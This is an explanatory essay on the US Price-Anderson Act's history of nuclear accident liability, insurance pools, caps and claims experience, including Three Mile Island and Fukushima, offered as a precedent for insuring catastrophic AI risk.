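# The Price-Anderson Act as a Precedent for Uninsurable AI Risk

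## What problem was the Price-Anderson Act written to solve?

The Price-Anderson Act is the United States law that determines who pays when an accident at a nuclear reactor harms the public. Congress passed it in 1957, and it is named for its sponsors, Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson. It requires reactor operators to carry private insurance. Originally, it also promised government money on top of that insurance and set a liability cap, a legal limit on the total damages that victims can collect for one accident. Congress has since rebuilt the scheme, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the sum now available per accident at about $16.3 billion, all of it from operators and their insurers. People who study AI risk are interested in the Act because it is a rare case of a government deciding in advance who would pay for an accident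 that might cost more than the responsible firm was worth.

### The impasse

Until 1954 the federal government owned every reactor in the country and bore the risks itself. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private firms own reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Private owners were legally liable for harm they caused. The act also required firms that leased nuclear fuel from the government to agree to hold the government harmless if that fuel did damage.

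Before the law passed, Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic business, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a major accident could do more damage than any contractor or insurance company had the assets to cover (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984, *Controlling the Atom*). The committee put off the issue because no private reactor would start up for years.

Insurers did not sell liability policies nearly as large as the nuclear industry wanted. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* (1959), an insider's account, Butler recalled that the first inquiries were for $50 million to $100 million of cover. At the time, a $5 million policy was "a big deal", and the entire world market would probably have covered no more than $20 million for any one risk. Insurers therefore formed pools, in which each company takes a small share of the same risk. One pool of 141 companies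 offered $46.5 million per site, and another of 105 companies offered $13.5 million. The total of $60 million was several times what any American industry had ever been able to buy.

Operators and reactor makers told Congress that the insurers' $60 million in coverage was not enough. Willis Gale, chairman of Commonwealth Edison in Chicago, argued that everyone would benefit from atomic power, so everyone should share the risk through the federal government. Philip Sporn of American Gas and Electric said that only running reactors could supply the data for judging the chance of a catastrophe, but the industry could not run them without some assurance that somebody could meet the claims. Hudson Searing of Consolidated Edison had said in 1955 that his company was big enough to go ahead anyway, but by March 1956 he had changed his mind. Con Ed would build its reactor but would not fuel it until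 someone solved the insurance problem, and other utilities said they would not even begin construction. The insurers thought they had done their part. They were happy for the government to cover the rest by indemnity, a promise to pay damages that another party owes, as long as it did not compete with them as an insurer.

These witnesses had an obvious interest in the answer, and some evidence points the other way. In January 1956, a panel commissioned by the Joint Committee concluded that it would be two or three years before a lack of insurance could delay anyone, and it regarded a federal insurance program as a threat to private enterprise. The first Price-Anderson bill failed that summer in a partisan fight over whether the government should build its own reactors. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, then reported verbal assurances from industry that the delay would not impede its projects.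 Later that year, industry representatives again said they could not carry the risk.

Mazuzan and Walker also show that the government did little calculation in choosing how much indemnity to offer. The AEC's staff wanted an unlimited indemnity because they thought nobody could name a realistic maximum. Anderson, who had run an insurance agency before he went into politics, doubted that Congress would approve one. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion, and Anderson accepted that figure.

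### WASH-740 and the Act

Anderson also asked for a proper study of what a reactor accident could do, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory. The AEC published the resulting report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, in March 1957. It is better known by its document number, WASH-740.

Brookhaven's researchers considered three accidents at a hypothetical reactor with 100 to 200 megawatts of electrical output, beside a large body of water and about thirty miles from a major city. They assumed it had run for 180 days, long enough to accumulate an essentially full stock of radioactive fission products. In the mildest accident, the containment building kept everything in. In a worse one, the radioactive gases, the iodine, and 1 percent of the strontium escaped. In the worst, half the fission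 products escaped, and the harm depended heavily on the weather and the size of the particles. Estimates for the worst accident ranged from no deaths to 3,400, no injuries to 43,000, and $500,000 to about $7 billion in property damage. The researchers leaned toward pessimistic values where they were unsure, but they would not call $7 billion a ceiling, because an unlucky enough combination of conditions could do worse. Nine months earlier, the AEC had told the Joint Committee that a complete release from a 200-megawatt plant might do at most $900 million in property damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the estimates in an update that Congress requested in 1964 were even worse, simply because reactors had grown.

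The researchers had even less evidence for estimating the probability of a major release. Some experts refused to give a number. Others put the yearly chance between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor, but the study warned that such numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact."

The House passed a revised bill in July 1957, the Senate followed in August, and President Eisenhower signed it on September 2. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957) aims "to protect the public and to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry." It was meant to give victims a fund to draw on and to remove the threat of ruin that, according to the industry, kept private firms out. Operators of large power reactors had to buy all the liability insurance that private companies would sell. Above that amount, the government would indemnify them, and anyone else who might be liable, for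 up to $500 million. Liability was capped at the sum of the two amounts.

That came to $560 million. In the worst case described in WASH-740, which Congress had before it voted, the money would have covered about 8 percent of property damage alone. Victims would have had to rely on a later Congress to vote more money for the rest. Brown (2021), in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, a study for a group of contractors who benefit from the Act, gives the argument that without the scheme, a very large accident would bankrupt the company and leave the injured with nothing. This is a fair argument, but it supports a guaranteed fund more clearly than a cap on liability.

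### Why insurers stopped at $60 million

Insurance depends on averages. Suppose a million drivers each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $5,000 crash this year. The insurer expects 10,000 crashes, and if the crashes are independent, the actual number will usually be within a couple of percent of that. It can charge each driver $50 plus expenses and be fairly confident of paying every claim. With n policies and a small yearly chance p of a claim on each, the typical swing in claims, as a share of the average, is about 1/√(np). For the drivers, that is 1 percent. For ten reactors with a one-in-100,000 chance each, the swing is a hundred times the average. The insurer would pay nothing in almost every year, but would owe a very large sum in the rare year with an accident.

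The reactor insurers did not know p either, because there was no record of losses to estimate it from. Multiplying WASH-740's $7 billion by the experts' highest and lowest probabilities gives an average cost of anywhere from $70,000 to $7 per reactor per year. No actuary can set a price from a range that wide. Yet even the higher figure is less than the pools first quoted for covering their own small share of the risk, which was $130,000 a year for the Yankee plant in Massachusetts and $250,000 for the Dresden plant in Illinois. So the average cost was probably not the real obstacle.

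Insurers could face the whole loss at once, having collected very little in premiums to cover it. Butler expected the larger pool to collect between $500,000 and $1 million in premiums in 1959, while it had $46.5 million at stake on a single site. At that rate, one full claim would have equaled between 46 and 93 years of premiums. He also worried about delayed claims, since a leukemia might appear long after the accident and look like any other leukemia.

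Pooling also does little for correlated losses, which hit many policyholders at once, as when a hurricane damages every house along a coast. A reactor accident could have led to claims on the policies of the operator, its suppliers and its neighbors, and the same insurers might have had to pay them all. Starting in March 1958, insurers therefore wrote nuclear exclusions into their ordinary business policies, so that they would have to pay for a reactor accident only through the pools.

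Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest parties to be the most eager to buy insurance, as when people who already feel ill seek life insurance. American insurers had seen this among themselves. Members of earlier voluntary pools had used them for risks they did not want to keep, and the pools had lost money. The nuclear pools removed that choice by requiring members to place all their reactor business there.

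The bill also raised concerns about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Representative Chet Holifield, who dissented from the Joint Committee's report in 1956, thought the bill would invite private firms to take undue risks with public safety. As evidence of the danger, he pointed to the "hardheaded insurance companies" that would not write full cover. The insurers also worried about carelessness, and had told the AEC that stringent safety standards must remain a condition of every license.

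Together, these difficulties made the largest reactor accidents an uninsurable risk, meaning one that private insurers will not cover at a price buyers will pay or that no insurer could pay out on. A $7 billion accident was uninsurable for the second reason alone.

### Liability as a bond

Liability also gives firms a reason to prevent harm. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a victim has to prove that the firm was careless. Strict liability drops that requirement, so a company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the neighbor's cracked wall even if it laid the charge carefully. This matters for a technology that few outsiders understand, because proving fault could take years. According to Brown, Congress was still worried in 1966 that some states might not apply strict liability to a serious reactor accident.

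Neither rule does much to deter a firm that cannot pay. Such a firm is called judgment-proof. A haulier whose only asset is a $50,000 truck has little more to fear from a $5 million verdict than from a $50,000 one. Large companies are in the same position if the accident is large enough. Suppose an uninsured operator worth $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a $7 billion accident, and a repair costing $30,000 a year would remove the danger. The repair is worth making because it would prevent an average of $70,000 in damage a year. But the operator can lose only its $1 billion, so the repair saves it an average of just $10,000 a year. If it considered only its own finances, it would not make the repair. McCune's warning about damage beyond any company's assets therefore applies to safety as well, though he seems to have meant it only about money.

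One way around this is a bond, which is money or other value that a party forfeits if its product causes the harm it was supposed to avoid. A builder might leave $100,000 with a town and lose it if the new road cracks within five years. The deposit pays for repairs and gives the builder a reason to do the job properly. A builder who expects cracks will be reluctant to put the money down, so a willingness to do so also gives the town some evidence that the builder expects the road to last.

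Liability works like a bond posted with the public when the law makes a firm answer for an accident and show beforehand that it has the funds, whether in insurance, reserves or pledges from other firms. Any outsider who provides the money then has a reason to monitor the firm. The nuclear insurance pools inspected the sites they insured and priced the first million dollars of cover by the reactor's type, use, size, location and containment.

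As a financial guarantee of reactor safety, the 1957 Act put little private money at stake. Private insurers would cover the first $60 million of damage. Taxpayers would cover the next $500 million, in return for a yearly fee of $30 per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, or roughly $24,000 a year for a commercial reactor of Dresden's size. Holifield took the reluctance to stand behind reactors as a sign of how dangerous they were. That does not necessarily follow, since a company's directors can sincerely believe the odds of an accident are a million to one and still decline to risk the company. At the 1956 hearings, Anderson asked why such careful people needed an indemnity at all. Senator Henry Jackson replied that what mattered was the total damage somebody would have to pay for, not the number of accidents.

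The same difficulty now faces AI developers, the firms that build and release AI models. If a developer's system did more damage than the developer was worth, a court could award the full sum, but the victims would collect only part of it. The developer would therefore have had a financial reason to guard against only that part. Insurers may or may not find AI risk easier to price than reactor risk. Either way, can the law make developers cover losses larger than their own worth?

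## Who pays after a reactor accident under the Act?

Congress made reactor operators cover one another. If an accident does more damage than the site's insurance will pay for, the owner of every US reactor with at least 100 megawatts of electrical capacity owes a share of the rest. Every commercial reactor now running is at least that large. Above a fixed total, the owners owe nothing more, and victims depend on Congress for any further compensation.

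### The layers

The first money comes from the primary layer, the private insurance that each reactor site must carry. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, the section of the federal code that holds the Act, as published by OpenJurist, operators of large reactors must buy as much liability insurance as private companies will sell at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms. Because the law sets no dollar figure, the requirement can rise whenever insurers offer more. It went from $450 million to $500 million on January 1, 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The $500 million covers a whole site, so three reactors side by side share one policy, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975.

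Next comes the secondary layer, the pool made up of retrospective premiums. These are payments that each reactor's owner owes only after an accident somewhere in the fleet exceeds the primary layer. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service put the maximum at about $158.0 million per reactor, payable at no more than $24.7 million a year. The pool had 95 members: the 94 licensed reactors plus San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which has closed but still takes part. If claims and legal costs exceed both layers, each reactor can owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or $7.9 million. The most that private parties can have to pay for one accident is then

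$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

That sum is also the liability cap. Published totals differ slightly because they use different reactor counts. In an earlier edition of its brief, the Congressional Research Service counted 94 reactors and calculated a total of $16.1 billion. Its *Nuclear Energy* (2026), updated in August, still lists 94 licensed reactors, though owners plan to restart three closed ones. Those three would add about $500 million if they joined the pool. An international convention could add only about $57 million more.

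The secondary layer consists of operators' promises to pay after an accident, and they pay nothing substantial into it before then. NRC officials write that the layer "contains" about $15 billion, but no fund holds that money. Congress gave the NRC ways to back and enforce the promises. If an operator cannot pay, the NRC may guarantee the premium and recover the money through a lien on the plant and its revenues. It can also require the operator to agree in advance to lose its license.

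The annual limit keeps the bills within what operators can afford. In *Response Sheet*, Hanson (2021), then NRC chairman, commented on a draft report to Congress for which analysts had examined selected operators' accounts. The analysts concluded that the companies could afford an annual charge of somewhere between $20 million and $50 million. Above $50 million, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. The present limit of $24.7 million is near the cautious end of that range.

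Operators owe the same maximum for every large reactor, however well they run it. Quattrochi, of the insurance pool American Nuclear Insurers, told a Senate hearing in 2002 that very few utilities would agree to cover one another's accidents without a cap, since a company in New York would be paying for an accident in California. That is a convincing reason to limit what one operator owes for another's accident, but it does not explain why the operator whose reactor failed should stop paying at the same point. Congress could have capped the premiums and left that operator liable for the remainder.

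The money compensates the public for injury, illness, death, property damage and the living expenses of people who evacuate, including as a precaution when no radiation escapes. It does not cover damage to the operator's own plant, workers' compensation claims or acts of war. The NRC separately requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for cleaning up the site.

Any compensation above the cap depends on Congress. In 1975 Congress committed itself in the Act to review any accident that large and take whatever action it thought necessary. In 1988 it restated the goal as "full and prompt compensation" for all public claims and set a procedure. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the shortfall, possible sources of money and at least one compensation plan. A Senate committee then has 20 days to consider the plan.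 After that, any senator who favors the plan can force it onto the floor, where debate is limited to ten hours.

The procedure can speed up a vote but cannot guarantee the result. Congress has set no money aside, and it can still tax reactor operators to pay for a plan. This is a backstop, meaning government money, promised or expected, for losses above what private parties pay. But Congress has not promised a specific amount, and a later Congress could decline to keep the promise. The backstop has never been needed, because even the claims from Three Mile Island in 1979 stayed within the primary layer.

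### A $5 billion accident and a $100 billion accident

If an accident did $5 billion of damage to the public, the site's insurers would pay the first $500 million, ignoring legal costs. The remaining $4.5 billion would be divided among 95 reactors, at about $47.4 million each. Owners would pay $24.7 million per reactor in the first year and $22.7 million in the second.

The operator that had the accident would lose its reactor, but it pays no more per reactor toward the damage than any other operator. If it owns only that one, it pays for about 1 percent of the damage, while a blameless company with ten reactors pays $474 million.

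By the end of the first year, the two layers would have provided at most about $2.8 billion. If valid claims came in faster than the money, the NRC would have to ask Congress for an advance or borrow from the Treasury up to the amount Congress had already authorized. The operators would repay the advance, with interest, out of later premiums, so taxpayers would only be lending the money. Victims might still have to wait for Congress to vote.

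A $100 billion accident would use up all the coverage under the Act. Insurers would pay $500 million and operators about $15.8 billion, including the surcharge. No one is legally liable for the remaining $84 billion or so. If Congress provided no more money, victims would collect on average about 16 cents per dollar of loss. Full payment would also take more than six years, because each operator would pay its $158 million premium at $24.7 million a year.

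Once a federal court finds that claims may exceed the cap, payments beyond 15 percent of the cap, or about $2.4 billion, need its approval. The court must adopt a plan that divides the money between injury and property claims and reserves some for illnesses discovered later. Otherwise, early claimants could use up the fund before any cancers appeared.

The limit might be higher for an accident at several reactors. The Congressional Research Service estimates that it would be $47.8 billion if three reactors on one site released radiation together, as at Fukushima in 2011, because each reactor would trigger a separate call on the pool. Congress's share of a $100 billion disaster would then fall to about $52 billion, and every reactor in the country would owe nearly $500 million. This reading is debatable because the cap applies to "a single nuclear incident", and a court could decide that an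 earthquake and the meltdowns that followed were one incident.

The draft report that Hanson reviewed gives some idea of how these two cases compare with modeled accidents. It collects the costliest accidents that operators of five plants modeled when they applied to renew their licenses. Off-site costs, in 2019 dollars, ranged from about $6 billion for one reactor at Nine Mile Point, in a rural area, to about $57 billion for Fermi 2, in an urban one. At three of the five plants, the worst case exceeded today's cap. The modelers estimated the chance of the Fermi accident at roughly one in 140,000 per year. A $5 billion accident would cost slightly less than the smallest of these worst cases. A $100 billion accident would cost far more than the largest, but so did the damage at Fukushima.

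### What happened to the government's $500 million

In 1957 the Act was a federal guarantee behind the nuclear industry. For large reactors, it effectively stopped being one in November 1982, though many people still think of it that way.

Good sources disagree about whether the federal government still indemnifies the operators of large reactors. The Congressional Research Service writes that the NRC indemnifies reactor operators against damage awards above the cap. In the draft that Hanson reviewed, the NRC holds that federal indemnity for large operating reactors has effectively ended.

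The statute, as OpenJurist prints it, supports the NRC's account. Subsection (c) offers indemnity only to operators from whom the NRC requires less than $560 million of financial protection. The required protection for a large reactor is more than $15 billion, because it includes the retrospective premiums as well as the $500 million policy. The same subsection limits the indemnity to $500 million and subtracts any required protection above $60 million, which leaves no indemnity for a large reactor.

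The government also has nothing to indemnify above the cap, because the cap itself limits the damages the operator owes. The Congressional Research Service is right that, in practice, any payment above the limit would need Congress's approval.

The indemnity disappeared by arithmetic. In 1965 Congress provided that it would fall by a dollar for every dollar of required private cover above $60 million, while the total stayed at $560 million. Private insurance then grew slowly, reaching $125 million per site in 1975. That December Congress created the secondary layer, with premiums of up to $5 million per reactor. Senator John Tunney argued that the federal money had been there to give a young industry time to prove its safety and grow strong enough to carry its own risks. If insurers offered P million dollars per site and there were N large reactors, the government's remaining exposure, in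 millions, was

560 − P − 5N.

In November 1982, the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor. By then insurers were offering $160 million in coverage, and eighty premiums of $5 million added $400 million, so the government's exposure fell to zero. After that, each new reactor raised the cap by $5 million.

The 1957 arrangement still applies, almost unchanged, to reactors below 100 megawatts. The operator of a small power reactor buys between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's capacity and how many people live nearby, and owes no retrospective premiums. The government indemnifies the operator for up to another $500 million, less any required insurance above $60 million, so the liability cap never exceeds $560 million. Universities with research reactors need no insurance, and the NRC indemnifies them for damage above $250,000.

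No commercial reactor now running is under 100 megawatts, but some planned ones are. The Congressional Research Service lists several, including an 80-megawatt X-energy reactor for Seadrift, Texas. A NuScale design would put up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. One policy of up to $74 million would cover all six, and the government would cover the next $486 million. Such a plant could produce 462 megawatts and still owe nothing toward accidents at other plants. The NRC has been studying whether to require more insurance from reactors under 100 megawatts.

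The Energy Department also indemnifies the contractors that run its nuclear facilities, up to $16.6 billion per accident since 2023. It can require them to carry insurance but does not have to, so public money can cover the damage from the first dollar. Congress substituted penalties for the contractors' liability. The department can fine contractors for safety violations, and their directors and employees can face criminal charges for knowingly and willfully breaking the rules.

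### Whom victims sue and what they have to prove

If a faulty pump caused a reactor accident, a neighbor suing under ordinary law might have to find out whether the operator, the pump's maker or the engineers who installed it were to blame, and then hope that the responsible party could pay. The Act avoids this by "channelling" liability, which means directing all of it, in law or in effect, to one party, no matter who else contributed to the accident.

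In the United States, liability is channelled to the operator in effect. A court could still find the pump maker liable, but the operator's insurance and the pool cover anyone who might be legally responsible, so the neighbor can bring the claim to the operator. At Three Mile Island, the scheme covered the plant's owners and the companies that had supplied design, equipment and maintenance. This is convenient for victims, and suppliers like it because it covers their liability. But the maker of the faulty pump contributes nothing to the public's losses, so its liability to the public gives it little reason to build better pumps.

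Insurers began to write nuclear exclusions in 1958, and according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, all property and liability policies in the country now exclude nuclear accidents. A family that has to abandon its house cannot claim on its home insurance and must turn to the Price-Anderson money. If damage exceeds the cap, the family's own insurance will not cover the shortfall.

The 1957 Act left it to each state whether to apply strict liability, and many did not. To address this without writing a federal liability rule, Congress in 1966 let the NRC's predecessor require operators and their insurers to waive certain legal defenses in advance. The waiver takes effect if the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". To do so, the regulator must find both that a substantial amount of radiation has reached places off the site and that it has caused, or probably will cause,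 substantial damage there.

After such a declaration, the operator cannot argue that it took proper care, that the victim was careless or that it has immunity as a charity or public body. It also cannot object that a claim is too old if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. The 1966 amendments ended this protection for late claims ten years after the accident. Congress extended the limit to twenty years in 1975 and removed it in 1988. Victims must still take reasonable steps to limit their losses, and the operator can still use these defenses against people who deliberately caused the accident or their own injury.

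The result is close to strict liability, but only for accidents that the NRC declares extraordinary. For lesser accidents, state law applies where it does not conflict with the Act. Most courts have judged an operator's conduct by the federal limits on radiation dose. A neighbor who fell ill after a smaller release would therefore have to show that the operator had exceeded a dose limit.

Even when defenses are waived, a victim generally still has to prove that the radiation more likely than not caused the illness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release exposes 100,000 people and 44,000 of them eventually develop cancer, compared with 40,000 had there been no accident. The accident caused 4,000 cancers, but the chance that it caused any one patient's cancer is only 4,000 in 44,000, or about 9 percent. If statistics were the only evidence, all 44,000 would lose their cases and the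 operator would pay nothing for the 4,000 cancers.

A presidential commission studied this problem in 1990 at Congress's request. It considered small payments to everyone exposed, but thought these would overpay the healthy and underpay the sick. It also considered paying everyone who developed cancer, but thought this would be far too expensive. It settled on payments in proportion to the probability that the accident caused the illness, with nothing below some minimum. Congress held hearings on the commission's report but took no further action, so state law still governs these claims.

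The rules on where to sue are simpler. After Three Mile Island produced more than 150 separate cases in various courts, Congress in 1988 gave jurisdiction to the federal court for the district where the accident happens and let defendants or the NRC move cases there from state courts. In a large accident, a panel of federal judges can consolidate similar claims and decide which kinds to hear first. Insurers and the government can make emergency payments to people in immediate need before the claims are resolved, without asking them to sign away their claims.

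Courts have disagreed about when the Act allows punitive damages, which are added to compensation as punishment. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule them out. Four years later Congress barred them against anyone "on behalf of whom the United States is obligated to make payments" under an indemnity agreement. A federal court in Colorado read that as protecting any defendant with such an agreement, whether or not the government ended up paying. In 1995 the Third Circuit Court of Appeals disagreed, holding that Congress had meant only to keep federal money from going toward punishment, so plaintiffs could still seek punitive damages from the two private layers.

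The Third Circuit's reading fits the Act's wording better. The government is not obliged to pay damages for a large reactor, so the reactor's operator can still face punitive damages. But these would come out of the same limited fund as compensation, so a windfall for one victim could leave less for another. The judges suggested that a court could address this by having compensation paid first. The draft that Hanson reviewed asks Congress to clarify which reading it meant.

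### How the cap grew, and how long the Act will last

For its first quarter-century, the cap stayed at $560 million while prices rose. The dollar figures below come from Hanson.

| Date | Private insurance per site | Most each large reactor could owe | Liability cap | Cap in 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | nothing | $560 million | about $5 billion |
| November 1982 | $160 million | $5 million | $560 million | about $1.5 billion |
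| 1988 | $200 million | $63 million plus 5 percent | $7.3 billion | about $16 billion |
| October 2020 | $450 million | $131 million plus 5 percent | $13.4 billion | about $13 billion |

The cap had lost more than two-thirds of its original value by the time the government's exposure disappeared. Congress reversed this in the 1988 amendments by raising the maximum premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor and telling the NRC to adjust it for inflation at least every five years. It also doubled the annual limit to $10 million and added the 5 percent surcharge. The new premium was a compromise between the money victims might need and what operators could afford.

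The cap depends on the number of reactors in the pool as well as the premium, so indexing the premium did not fully protect the cap's value. The cap was worth less in 2020 than in 1988 mainly because the number of operating reactors in the country fell, from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020. An operator that closes a plant can get the NRC's permission to leave the pool, which leaves less money for victims of an accident at another company's reactor.

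In 2005 Congress raised the maximum premium again, to $95.8 million, and the annual limit to $15 million, and indexed the annual limit too. It also let a plant with several reactors count as one reactor in the pool if each has a capacity of 100 to 300 megawatts and their combined capacity is no more than 1,300. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe up to $165.9 million after an accident at another plant, instead of $995.6 million. Nobody had built such a plant by early 2025.

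The 2024 amendments changed much less. They raised the limit for Energy Department contractors' accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion and extended the Act by forty years, to the end of 2065. The expiry date matters only for new reactors, because those already covered stay covered for as long as they run.

The draft that Hanson reviewed recommended a ten-year extension, so that Congress could reconsider the Act as old plants closed and new designs arrived. Congress did not change the 100-megawatt threshold, the $560 million limit for small reactors or the wording on punitive damages. The laws that renewed the Act in 1975, 1988 and 2005 also rewrote its financial terms. Congress can still amend the Act at any time, but it will not face another renewal deadline for four decades.

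## What have real accidents shown about capped and uncapped liability?

American reactor operators have never had to pay for one another's losses. The Congressional Research Service found no case since 1957 in which damage to the public exceeded the primary layer of private insurance, so American experience shows only how the system handles small claims. The best evidence on very large accidents comes from Fukushima in Japan, where the operator had uncapped liability but could not have paid on its own.

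### Sixty years of American claims

*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress, counts 243 alleged incidents that led to claims on the nuclear insurance pool between 1957 and 2018. The pool paid out about $522 million, of which $148 million went to claimants and $374 million went to investigating and defending claims. Legal costs come out of the same coverage as compensation, so a long court fight can leave less money for victims.

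Ten class actions alone cost nearly $291 million to handle. The most expensive claim appears to have come from people living near two nuclear fuel plants in western Pennsylvania, not from an accident at a power reactor. Babcock & Wilcox, which had run the plants, settled with hundreds of the residents over the insurers' objections. The claim cost the insurance pool $183 million, including $80 million for the claimants. Nearly a hundred more people then filed similar suits, and a court dismissed those suits.

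Excluding that case and Three Mile Island, legal costs come to about nine times compensation. Leaving out only what claimants received in those two cases raises the ratio to nearly 15, but this overstates the imbalance because it still counts their legal costs.

The insurers think this record shows that courts are good at exposing baseless claims. That may be right, since most claims came from workers or neighbors who blamed routine releases within federal limits. But the figures don't distinguish baseless claims from those of people whose illness did come from radiation but who could not prove it. Some claims from the past decade concern exposures in the 1960s, and evidence that old is hard for anyone to assemble.

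The $522 million also leaves out the nuclear weapons plants that contractors run for the Energy Department. A jury awarded nearly $1 billion to neighbors of one plant, Rocky Flats in Colorado. The contractors settled in 2016 for $375 million, which the federal government covered. The settlement was about two and a half times what the insurance pool paid to claimants in six decades.

### Three Mile Island

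On March 28, 1979, the core of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partly melted after equipment failures, design problems and mistakes by workers. Very little radiation escaped. Two days later, the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children within five miles to leave.

The insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours of that advice and handed out money for food, lodging and travel. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the adjusters asked families to return whatever they did not spend and got several thousand dollars back. The insurers later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In 1979 it was unclear whether the Act covered an evacuation if no radiation escaped, and Congress settled the question only in 1988.

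Residents also filed a class action over their economic losses, and the insurers settled it. In total, the accident cost the pool about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to handling and fighting claims. The Congressional Research Service describes the whole sum as damage payments, even though it includes those expenses.

People who said radiation had made them ill had less success in their claims. The insurers settled some early injury claims, but about 2,000 other plaintiffs were still in court in the 1990s. The NRC had decided in 1980 that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so the operator kept its usual legal defenses. The plaintiffs had to show that the operator had exposed them to more radiation than federal rules allowed and that this radiation had caused their illnesses.

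Ten of the 2,000 plaintiffs went first as test cases. Their experts argued that damaged trees near the plant and damaged chromosomes in residents' blood were signs of radiation doses far higher than officials had estimated. Federal judge Sylvia Rambo excluded much of this testimony and in 1996 dismissed all 2,000 cases for lack of evidence. In 1999 the Third Circuit Court of Appeals agreed that the ten had failed to prove large enough doses. It revived the other cases because those plaintiffs had never agreed to be bound by the result, but those cases also failed. The litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

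The courts may well have been right, since researchers have found no detectable health effects from the accident. But we can learn little from the case about how victims would fare after a larger release, when the operator would have caused some of the cancers but no plaintiff could show which ones.

The plant had a $140 million primary layer of insurance on the day of the accident. The NRC gives this figure, as does ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, which reprints a text by an insurance trade group. Arceneaux and colleagues give $160 million in their account of the accident, but elsewhere in their report they describe insurers raising the limit from $140 million to $160 million afterward. The claims therefore used about half of the primary layer, and the operators of other reactors owed nothing.

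Insurers offered more cover after the accident, and prices rose only modestly. After Fukushima, one company left the pool, but premiums did not change. This gives some reason to hope that private insurance can survive a first serious accident, although insurers have never had to pay out a full limit after a reactor accident.

The operator's losses were much larger than the public's. Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers spent. The operator's property insurance paid $300 million of that. The NRC worried that another operator might not be able to afford a cleanup, so it began requiring property insurance as well, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants.

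### Fukushima

Under a Japanese law of 1961, a reactor operator has strict, unlimited liability for nuclear damage, and victims cannot sue anyone else. The law therefore places all liability on the operator, which the American Act does only in effect. But the operator needed proof of funds for only ¥120 billion per site, or about $1.1 billion. It could also escape liability if a "grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" caused the damage.

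On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami about 45 feet high disabled most of its backup generators. Three reactors overheated and melted. The government refused to treat the disaster as legally exceptional, so the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was liable for all the damage. Private insurers had excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, but the government had promised to cover them, and it paid ¥120 billion.

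TEPCO's net worth at the end of that month was roughly ¥1.6 trillion. By late 2023 the government expected compensation to reach ¥9.2 trillion, and decontamination, storing contaminated soil and dismantling the reactors to take about ¥14 trillion more. So TEPCO was judgment-proof for most of the harm it had done. Bankruptcy would have been especially bad for victims because TEPCO's bondholders had a legal right to be paid first.

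The government decided to keep the company alive. In May 2011 TEPCO accepted its terms, which included setting no upper limit on compensation, cutting costs as far as possible and cooperating with an outside panel that would examine its management. The government then created a state-backed body to supply the money, which works as follows:

1. The government gives the body special bonds, which it can cash when it needs money. The first batch was worth ¥5 trillion, then about $60 billion, and the government had raised the limit to ¥15.4 trillion by the end of 2023.
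2. The body passes the cash to TEPCO, which uses it to pay claimants. TEPCO records the aid as income, so a new compensation bill does not make it insolvent.
3. Every Japanese company with a nuclear plant pays the body a yearly contribution. TEPCO pays an additional amount that depends on its finances.
4. The body hands these contributions to the Treasury until it has repaid what it drew.

The third step is much like the American secondary layer, because companies that were not involved in the accident help pay for it. Japan improvised this arrangement after the disaster, whereas Congress had set up its version in advance. But the Japanese version has no fixed total, and the state advances the cash so that victims do not have to wait for the operators' yearly payments.

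By 2022 TEPCO had paid more than ¥10 trillion, including some reimbursement for decontamination. This fits the Congressional Research Service's figure of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, which comes from press reports published when a dollar bought about ¥110. The same payments are worth considerably less in dollars at more recent exchange rates.

TEPCO is nominally the debtor, but many others share the cost. Its shareholders lost their dividends and most of the value of their shares, though its bondholders received their money in full. The state put in another ¥1 trillion in 2012 and took a majority of the votes. Electricity customers pay through the contributions that nuclear companies make, and since 2020 part of the compensation has come from a grid charge that even people who buy no nuclear power must pay. Taxpayers cover the interest on the government's borrowing and the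 cost of storing contaminated soil.

The American cap of $16.3 billion would have covered about 18 percent of a $90 billion bill. The $47.8 billion limit that might apply to an accident at three reactors would have covered about 53 percent.

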